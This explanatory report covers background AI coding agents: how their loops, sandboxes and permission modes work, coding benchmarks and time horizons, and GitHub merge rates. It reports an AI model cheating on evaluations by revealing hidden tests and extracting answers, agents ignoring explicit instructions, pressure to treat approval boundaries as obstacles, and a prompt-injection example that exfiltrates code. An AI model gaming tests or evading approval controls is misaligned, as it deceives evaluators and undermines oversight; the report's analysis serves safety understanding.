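# Autonomous AI coding agents that run in the background: capabilities, security risks and effects on work

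## What a background coding agent is and how it works

A background coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task using programming tools, without a person following each step, and reports when it stops. The task might be fixing a bug, adding a missing test or updating an outdated software library. The result is usually a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code repository (the shared, versioned store of a project's files). A maintainer can review, merge or reject the change. Well-known examples of these agents are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Google's Jules, which Google began to wind down in late 2026.

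Willison (2025), in *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, describes background coding agents as "fire-and-forget". A person sets a task, the agent works on it on a server, and some minutes later it submits a pull request. This definition fits cloud services best, but an agent on a laptop also works in the background if its settings let it run for an hour without asking questions. The same program can therefore be used as either an interactive assistant or a background agent.

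Background agents differ from plain chatbots and code-completion tools in four ways. A chatbot returns text that a person can copy into the project, and a code-completion tool proposes the next few lines for the programmer to accept or ignore. An agent acts through tools. The model outputs a request, such as to read a file or run a command, and software carries it out. The agent also keeps state across many steps, so a later command can depend on the result of an earlier one. It holds credentials that let it, for example, push code to a repository. Interactive agents share these three features. The fourth, which is specific to background agents, is that human review comes after the action. In a cautious interactive session, the developer sees a command before it runs and can refuse it. A developer who delegates to a background agent reviews a finished change, by which time the agent may have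 run hundreds of commands.

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the cloud agent helps make up for late review by recording its steps in commits (saved changes) and logs that a whole team can read. In "agent mode", which edits files directly on the developer's machine, decisions are lost unless somebody records them.

### From completion to cloud agents

GitHub Copilot, which GitHub previewed in 2021, suggested code while a programmer typed. It ran on an OpenAI model named Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for its agents. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, which it called an AI software engineer and equipped with its own command line, editor and browser. Google followed with Jules in December 2024. OpenAI released its cloud version of Codex in May 2025, and a few days later GitHub's coding agent and the public beta of Jules appeared on the same day (Willison,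 2026). Anthropic put Claude Code on the web that October. GitHub has since renamed its "coding agent" the "cloud agent". On 2 November 2026, *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (Hale, 2026) reported that Google had decided to retire Jules. Metro Libre's *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* adds that Google is moving Jules's functions into Antigravity, a development platform it launched in November 2025. Antigravity's Remote Agents now do much the same job, working in cloud virtual machines and returning a pull request, according to Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering*.

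### The agent loop

Every agent of this kind combines a model with a harness. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that runs the tool calls, holds the context and enforces permissions. An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the two work together in Codex:

1. A person supplies a task. The harness adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which already holds general instructions, a list of available tools, the sandbox rules and facts such as the current folder.
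2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it (permissions allowing) and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, whose next output can take account of a missing file, an error message or a failed test.
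5. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without any tool call. Control then goes back to the person.

Everything between one human message and that closing message is a turn, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, in which it may report success, ask a question or be mistaken. Nothing in the loop checks that the bug is gone unless the agent happens to run a test that would show it. Makers therefore add outer limits. GitHub cuts off every cloud session after 59 minutes. According to Google's *FAQ* of July 2026, Jules automatically retried a failing task and, if the task kept failing, marked it as failed and notified the user.

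Codex doesn't store the conversation on the server, so each request must include the whole conversation so far. The only other record of the agent's progress is the files it has changed. Long tasks are therefore expensive. If each step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments that models process), then *n* steps send a total of *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. Two hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each produce a conversation of 200,000 tokens, but the harness sends about 20 million. Caching removes most of this waste because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse its earlier computation. The cost of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

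Caching doesn't help a conversation fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction. This can lose important details. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a manual page for Claude Code, warns that a user's instruction such as "don't push" can stop applying if compaction removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for any instruction that must always apply.

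### One bug report, from assignment to pull request

In an invented example, a small stationer keeps the code of its online shop on GitHub. A customer buys three notebooks at 3.33 euros each with a 10 per cent discount. The invoice comes to 9.00 euros, but the customer expected 8.99. An employee reports this as an issue, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests, and a developer assigns the issue to a cloud agent.

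The developer can steer the agent most easily before it starts work. She can state the correct total, name files that the agent should leave alone, or ask for a plan first. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), Jules gained an "interactive plan" in August 2025, in which it asks the user clarifying questions before writing any code. Claude Code has a plan mode that normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.

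The harness now starts a fresh virtual machine, copies the repository into it and installs the libraries the shop needs. The model's first tool call searches the code for the word "discount". The second opens the file that computes invoices, which contains the bug. The program takes 10 per cent off the price of each notebook, which gives 2.997, rounds this to 3.00 and adds up the three rounded amounts. The agent writes a test that contains the customer's order, moves the rounding to the end of the calculation and runs all the project's tests.

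The new test passes, but an old one fails. The shop's refund code only works if every line of an invoice is a whole number of cents, and after the first edit some lines aren't. The harness appends the error message to the prompt. The model's second edit keeps the rounded amounts for refunds and uses the exact amounts for the total, and every test passes.

Background runs are meant to work without anyone present, but a person could have intervened at any point in this one. TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* reported at the launch that Copilot's agent pushes its changes to a draft pull request as it works, so a colleague can read along. Jules users could pause a task, or publish half-finished work to GitHub and take over. In a session with manual approval, the harness would have stopped before the edits and before most of the commands.

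The agent records its change on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shop's live code untouched. It then submits a pull request with a summary and ends its turn with a closing message. GitHub's default settings require human involvement from this point. Continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that build and test code when a repository changes, does not start on the agent's pull request until someone with write access approves the run. The agent cannot approve or merge its own work. The developer who requested the pull request cannot approve it either, so in a project that requires approvals, a second person has to review it.

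In this story, the second person notices that the invoice now shows three lines of 3.00 euros above a total of 8.99, which no test covers. The shop's accountant would have to decide whether that is acceptable. The reviewer says so in a comment that mentions the agent, and a new turn begins.

### Where the agent runs and what it can reach

An agent's reach matters mainly because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so the agent treats it as an instruction. A model receives the user's task, the project's files and the output of every command as one stream of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. OpenAI's example, which Willison reproduced in June 2025, is a fake bug report containing a request to run a short script and provide the output. The script sends the latest commit to an outside server.

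A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the damage from such an attack by restricting which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. How much it must restrict depends on where the agent runs.

An agent running without a sandbox on a developer's own machine starts with the developer's permissions, so it can reach server keys, cloud passwords, browser profiles and unrelated projects. Codex blocks much of this access by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026 version), the operating system prevents the agent's commands from writing outside the project folder or using the network, and Codex asks the user before it exceeds either limit. Claude Code is more permissive about reading. When a classifier handles approvals, the agent can read files outside the project unless the user has blocked this. Claude Code asks about the first such read in an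 interactive session but doesn't ask in background sessions.

A vendor's cloud container holds a copy of a repository but none of the developer's private files. OpenAI splits a Codex cloud run into a setup phase and an agent phase. During setup, the container has internet access to install libraries and can use secrets, such as a password for a private package store. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent phase, which is offline unless the customer has turned on internet access. GitHub puts Copilot's agent behind a firewall and lets it push to only one branch. Google gave Jules's virtual machines internet access and told users to keep passwords and keys out of their repositories. Willison also gives his research agents full network access, in repositories that contain nothing worth stealing.

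The third place is a CI job, where a project can run an agent as an automated step that reviews each new change or sorts incoming bug reports. No one is present to answer the agent's questions. CI jobs often have access to secrets, because the same system publishes packages and updates live websites, and on a public project a stranger may be able to trigger a job by opening an issue. The vendors therefore advise tight limits on what the agent can do. OpenAI lists a CI configuration in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. Anthropic suggests a mode named dontAsk, which refuses any action that would otherwise need a person's consent unless the project has approved it in advance.

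| | Developer's machine | Vendor's cloud container | CI job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The project, and often much of the rest of the disk for reading | A copy of the repository | Whatever the job copies in, usually the repository |
| Network | Off by default for Codex commands | Off by default in Codex, filtered for Copilot, open in Jules | Depends on the job's machine |
| Credentials | Potentially all of the developer's own | For Copilot, a right to push to one branch | Any secrets that the project gives the job |
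| An action beyond the limits | A prompt to the user, or a classifier's verdict | The container or firewall blocks it | The harness should refuse it |

Some products fit more than one column. Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, but users see it as a cloud product. Users of Copilot CLI, Copilot's command-line tool, can choose between a restricted environment on their own machine and an isolated one on GitHub's servers, as *About cloud and local sandboxes* in GitHub's documentation explains.

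At least two of these systems have restrictions that do not cover connected tools. Many agents reach issue trackers, databases or web browsers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to a model. The sandbox in Codex covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. According to GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall*, GitHub's firewall does not apply to MCP servers or to the setup steps that run before the agent starts. An agent whose command line has no internet access may therefore still reach the internet through a connected tool.

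### Permission modes

The sandbox limits what an action can reach, and a permission mode determines whether the action can run without a person's consent. Codex and Claude Code treat these as separate controls, which users can combine in ways that range from very cautious to reckless.

GitHub describes Copilot CLI as requiring explicit permission for all actions. Claude Code's Manual mode is similarly cautious and stops for approval before most file edits, commands and network requests. Its acceptEdits mode lets the agent change files inside the project folder and run a few common file commands without asking, but still asks about most other commands. Its bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all prompts and checks. Codex has an equivalent mode, nicknamed "yolo", that switches off both the approvals and the sandbox, and OpenAI labels it "not recommended".

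Neither manual approval nor bypassing permission checks works well for background tasks. Anthropic argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that with manual approval, a user cannot start a large task and walk away. Users also approve almost every prompt, so manual approval adds less safety than one might expect from the number of interruptions. Bypassing the checks leaves only the sandbox, if there is one, as protection. Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 to address these problems (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It replaces the person at the prompt with a classifier, a second model that only reviews proposed actions.

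In auto mode, the harness checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's rules, which can allow or forbid particular commands. It then approves reading and ordinary edits in the project folder, except for a few protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks, among other things, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a live system, merging a pull request that no human has approved, and disabling a test that guards a security feature. It lets the agent install libraries the project already lists and push to the repository it is working in. When Claude Code itself queries the classifier, it removes the results of tool calls, so hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach the classifier directly.

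Auto mode pauses and prompts the user again after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A non-interactive run has no user to prompt, so the harness withholds the action and the agent continues with the rest of the task. A finished run may therefore have skipped something the user expected.

Auto mode began as an option and became the default within months. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in it from 14 August. By late November, current versions used it by default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic defends the change with an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked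 89 per cent of the same commands. The gap is hard to dismiss, but Anthropic designed the study, and people have less reason to be careful with a project that is not theirs. Even on these figures, the classifier misses about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

In OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, a separate agent examines only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox or reach a blocked website. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action does not run. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company's own staff use Codex this way, with a compulsory sandbox and network access limited to expected destinations.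 Because actions inside the sandbox run without extra review, the approach depends heavily on setting the sandbox's limits well. Anthropic's classifier checks more of the agent's commands, so it has more chances to wrongly block or allow one.

### Instruction files, subagents and scheduled runs

Someone who hands over a task and leaves cannot correct small misunderstandings along the way, so teams write down standing instructions for the agent. Codex and Jules read a file named AGENTS.md, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Copilot has "custom instructions". A typical file explains how to build the project, which tests to run and which conventions to follow. In Codex, the harness gathers these instructions from several places, orders them from general to specific, and inserts them into the prompt before the task. Anyone who can edit the file can influence every later run. In Claude Code, the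 classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so edits to the file can influence it too.

An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of the job, such as searching a large codebase or testing a proposed fix. Google's Antigravity can coordinate a team of subagents on a big migration, giving each its own workspace so that their edits don't conflict, and assign other agents to run tests and challenge the changes. Delegation adds another layer of work that the person who set the task may lose track of. Claude Code's auto mode therefore has a classifier review a subagent's assignment before it starts, its actions while it runs, and its work and report at the end. If the final review flags a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

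Some agents can also start a task without a person. GitHub lets users set up automations that launch Copilot's agent at fixed times or in response to an event, such as a new issue. Google added scheduled tasks to Jules in December 2025, and Jules's product manager wrote that the company was betting on "proactive agents" (Kulkarni, 2025, *New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner*). OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs all the time. Automatic starts create a new opportunity for prompt injection, because a stranger who files an issue may be writing part of the prompt. GitHub's automations therefore ignore events from people without write access unless the owner allows them. The person who creates an automation chooses which tools it may use. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to that person, who cannot approve them.

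## Tests of agents working alone

Most published evidence on how often agents get a task right without help comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked by a fixed method. In a typical coding benchmark, an agent receives a written task and a copy of some code, works alone and submits a result, which a program marks as a pass or a fail. This is close to a background run, except that no reviewer sends the work back for another try.

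### How SWE-bench marks a bug fix

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the benchmark's makers built each task from a merged GitHub pull request that fixed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the changed tests or the human solution, which researchers call the gold patch.

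When the agent finishes, software applies its change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The invented stationer's invoice bug would work as a task of this kind. A hidden test would check the invoice total. The agent's first edit would fail because it broke the refund code, and its second would pass. The benchmark would record a success even though the invoice's lines no longer add up to its total, because no test checks whether they do.

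Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. It released this set in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, and AI companies soon quoted their models' scores on it at almost every model launch.

Even the cleaned-up set covers a narrow part of programming. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a web framework. The reviewers judged that an engineer who knew the code could finish about nine in ten of the tasks within an hour, and the human fixes in the quickest category change five lines on average. The harness also affects the result. Brand and Denain note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3 to 70.2 per cent with a custom harness.

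### Why the scores lost their value

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, and progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit by OpenAI to check whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

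The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The tests for one task from the mathematics library SymPy cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

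These percentages apply only to the hardest tasks. The flawed tasks among them number about 82, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10 per cent eight months earlier. An agent that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models had little room left to improve by solving more sound tasks.

Models still solved some of the flawed tasks, partly from memory. The benchmark's projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a Django feature that was only added in a later release. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the task description and the human fix.

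OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and the research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers, five to each suspect task, judged 34.1 per cent to be. OpenAI estimates the share at about 30 per cent. If that is right, sound tasks make up only about 70 per cent of the benchmark, so at least ten points of the 80.3 per cent score must have come from broken tasks.

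These errors can lower or raise scores, because strict tests fail good work and tests with low coverage pass incomplete fixes. The human engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but the Pylint and SymPy examples are public and easy to check. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks, because pull requests and their tests were never meant for evaluating models.

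### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Even sound tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers look for. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintained scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each pull request, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would.

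Maintainers sometimes reject fixes written by people too. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of them. METR counted that rate as a score of 100, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would get an adjusted score of 50.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The result was similar when METR counted a change as successful if a maintainer considered it more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable.

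The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests mainly because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or did not fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor but also produced more changes that passed without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models. Style problems can often be fixed after a reviewer's comment, but a change that passes every test without fixing the bug is more dangerous because a developer who relies on the tests will merge it.

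METR does not claim that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the work after review. It expects better prompting to close some of the gap. The maintainers worked without CI and on old issues, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study used one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

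METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked 31 such changes and found that the tests had wrongly failed a change on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than that among the hard tasks. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller. It is unclear from these data whether the gap is growing. The gap widened by 9.6 points a year across all five models, but this trend largely disappears when METR leaves out GPT-5, which was not the leader on this benchmark at its release. Merge rates of real pull requests provide a separate check that includes feedback and newer models.

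### Time horizons

A manager cannot tell from a benchmark percentage how big a job an agent can take on. METR tried to express this in terms of how long the work takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours. Its equation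 is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × ln(*h* / *t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50 per cent horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50 per cent.

Two points are enough to draw the curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of four to one, so *b* = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. The odds of success therefore fall by a third each time the task doubles in length.

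| Length of task for a skilled human | Implied success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

Because the decline is slow, a team that accepts failure half the time could give this agent jobs of nearly five hours, but a team that wants nine successes in ten would have to limit jobs to about seven minutes.

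The shorter time horizons in the table are less reliable than the longer ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while the usual relationship roughly holds outside that range. A model's horizon can therefore jump from 3 to 30 minutes with little real progress, and the exact time within that range at which its success curve crosses 80 or 90 per cent means little.

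The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the time an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 50 per cent success rate also does not mean that a second attempt will probably work. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, between 90 minutes and three hours long, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

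METR's human times come from testers who had no background knowledge of each task, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the codebase would often be quicker, so a "two-hour task" may take that person less than two hours. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the measure is close to meaningless because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. This weakens any claim about what share of a job an agent could do, but it matters less when comparing models on the same tasks.

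Those comparisons show rapid growth. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these METR estimates:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR had already moved to a larger suite in January 2026, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

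On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than its earlier tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially in the new data.

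### When the agent cheats

Cheating, like the shortage of hard tasks, makes agents difficult to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

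The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs. If METR marks them as failures, as it normally does, the 50 per cent horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no data, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

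METR considers none of the three figures robust. Marking a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if there had been no loophole. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

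METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in everyday use may be higher or lower. Agents in everyday use also have the opportunity to cheat, because a background agent that has to make a project's tests pass can usually read those tests and often edit them.

### Work that a program cannot mark

SWE-bench and the original time-horizon suite contain only tasks that a program can mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives success rates for research work inside the company, where requirements are less clearly defined. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25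 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such company data that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. The gap appears real, since a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at well over half of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Part of it may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so they could get more done in four hours than a METR tester would. The company data is still a better guide to delegation inside an established project, where the task description leaves out much of the necessary knowledge.

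Some work has no agreed test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a method called shadow evaluation to assess such work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent, which could not look up the answer. The agent wrote a paper, and one of the original paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, graded it as a conference reviewer would.

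Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, 3,000 dollars of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in OpenClaw itself. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

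Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified the papers.

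An AI reviewer was available throughout, and it never accepted a draft. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the study. Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether the AI reviewer recognises good research, because it only saw bad papers and might have rejected anything. An automatic grader would therefore need testing against human experts before it could replace them here. Newsroom America reports a similar limit in METR's November update, where METR's staff did not consider any evaluation designed by an AI model useful.

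Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers also gave the agents some help by extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking for rewrites of unreadable drafts. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

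## What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

In METR's study, maintainers judged each benchmark fix on a single attempt. Maintainers of a real project can also ask for changes, rewrite the code themselves or leave the pull request unanswered. For open-source projects, GitHub keeps a public record of these responses and of every file's later history. Researchers can use this record to follow an agent's code for months, provided they can tell that an agent wrote it.

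### How researchers find agents' work

Most studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Its makers searched GitHub for pull requests with marks left by five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Claude Code and the agent in the code editor Cursor.

| Agent | Mark that AIDev searches for | Start of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | Devin's own bot account | 24 December 2024 |
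| Copilot | Branch name beginning with "copilot/" | 1 January 2025 |
| Cursor | Branch name beginning with "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 |
| Claude Code | The words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 |
| Codex | Branch name beginning with "codex/" | 16 May 2025 |

Most of the studies use a dataset release that ends on 1 August 2025 and holds 932,791 pull requests. Researchers usually use the subset from projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, and a rough sign of popularity). *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) counts 33,596 pull requests in this subset, from 2,807 repositories. Codex accounts for 65 per cent of them and Claude Code for little more than 1 per cent, so any total for "agents" mostly describes Codex. A later release runs to 24 October 2025 and adds Google's Jules.

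AIDev identifies some agents more reliably than others. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, but Claude Code works under the developer's own account. *AgenTag* (2026) explains that AIDev can recognise Claude Code only by the lines the tool adds to the pull request's text. If a developer deletes those lines, the pull request looks like human work. AIDev also misses agent code that a developer pushes without opening a pull request.

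Some of the hidden work can be detected in a pull request's commits. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) calls a pull request "silent-agent" if a developer or an ordinary bot opened it but at least one commit carries an agent's signature. To find such cases, the researchers checked every commit in 339,196 pull requests against 14 rules. This method misses agents that leave no signature.

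The same problem affects the human comparison group. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) inspected AIDev's sample of human pull requests and removed 1,044 that bots or agents had created. If it started with all 6,618 pull requests that *AgenTag* reports for the sample, nearly one in six was mislabeled. Such mistakes make agents and people look more alike than they are.

### How often projects merge agents' work

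In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev that had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. The projects merged 69.3 per cent of them.

Merge rates varied widely by type of task. Projects merged 84.0 per cent of routine chores and 82.1 per cent of documentation changes, but only 66.1 per cent of new features and 66.0 per cent of bug fixes. Changes meant to make software faster had the lowest rate, at 55.4 per cent. Agents may be better at well-defined tasks, but Pinna and colleagues note that reviewers may also judge documentation less strictly than code.

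Each agent's merge rate depends heavily on which pull requests a study counts. The first column below divides merged pull requests by all those submitted, using counts from Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). The second excludes pull requests that were still open, as *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) does. The third gives the results of Pinna and colleagues, who also excluded pull requests without a review or comment.

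| Author | Merged, of all submitted | Merged, of all closed | Merged, of closed with a review or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| People | 76.4% | 82.6% | – |

Copilot's figure rises 25 points from the leftmost column to the rightmost, while Codex's falls by almost five. Codex does slightly better than people in the two columns that include them, and every other agent does worse. The leader for new features also depends on which pull requests are counted. Claude Code leads among reviewed pull requests with 72.6 per cent, though on a small sample. Among all submitted pull requests, Rahman and colleagues put Claude Code at 57 per cent and Codex at 81.

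### Rejections and revisions

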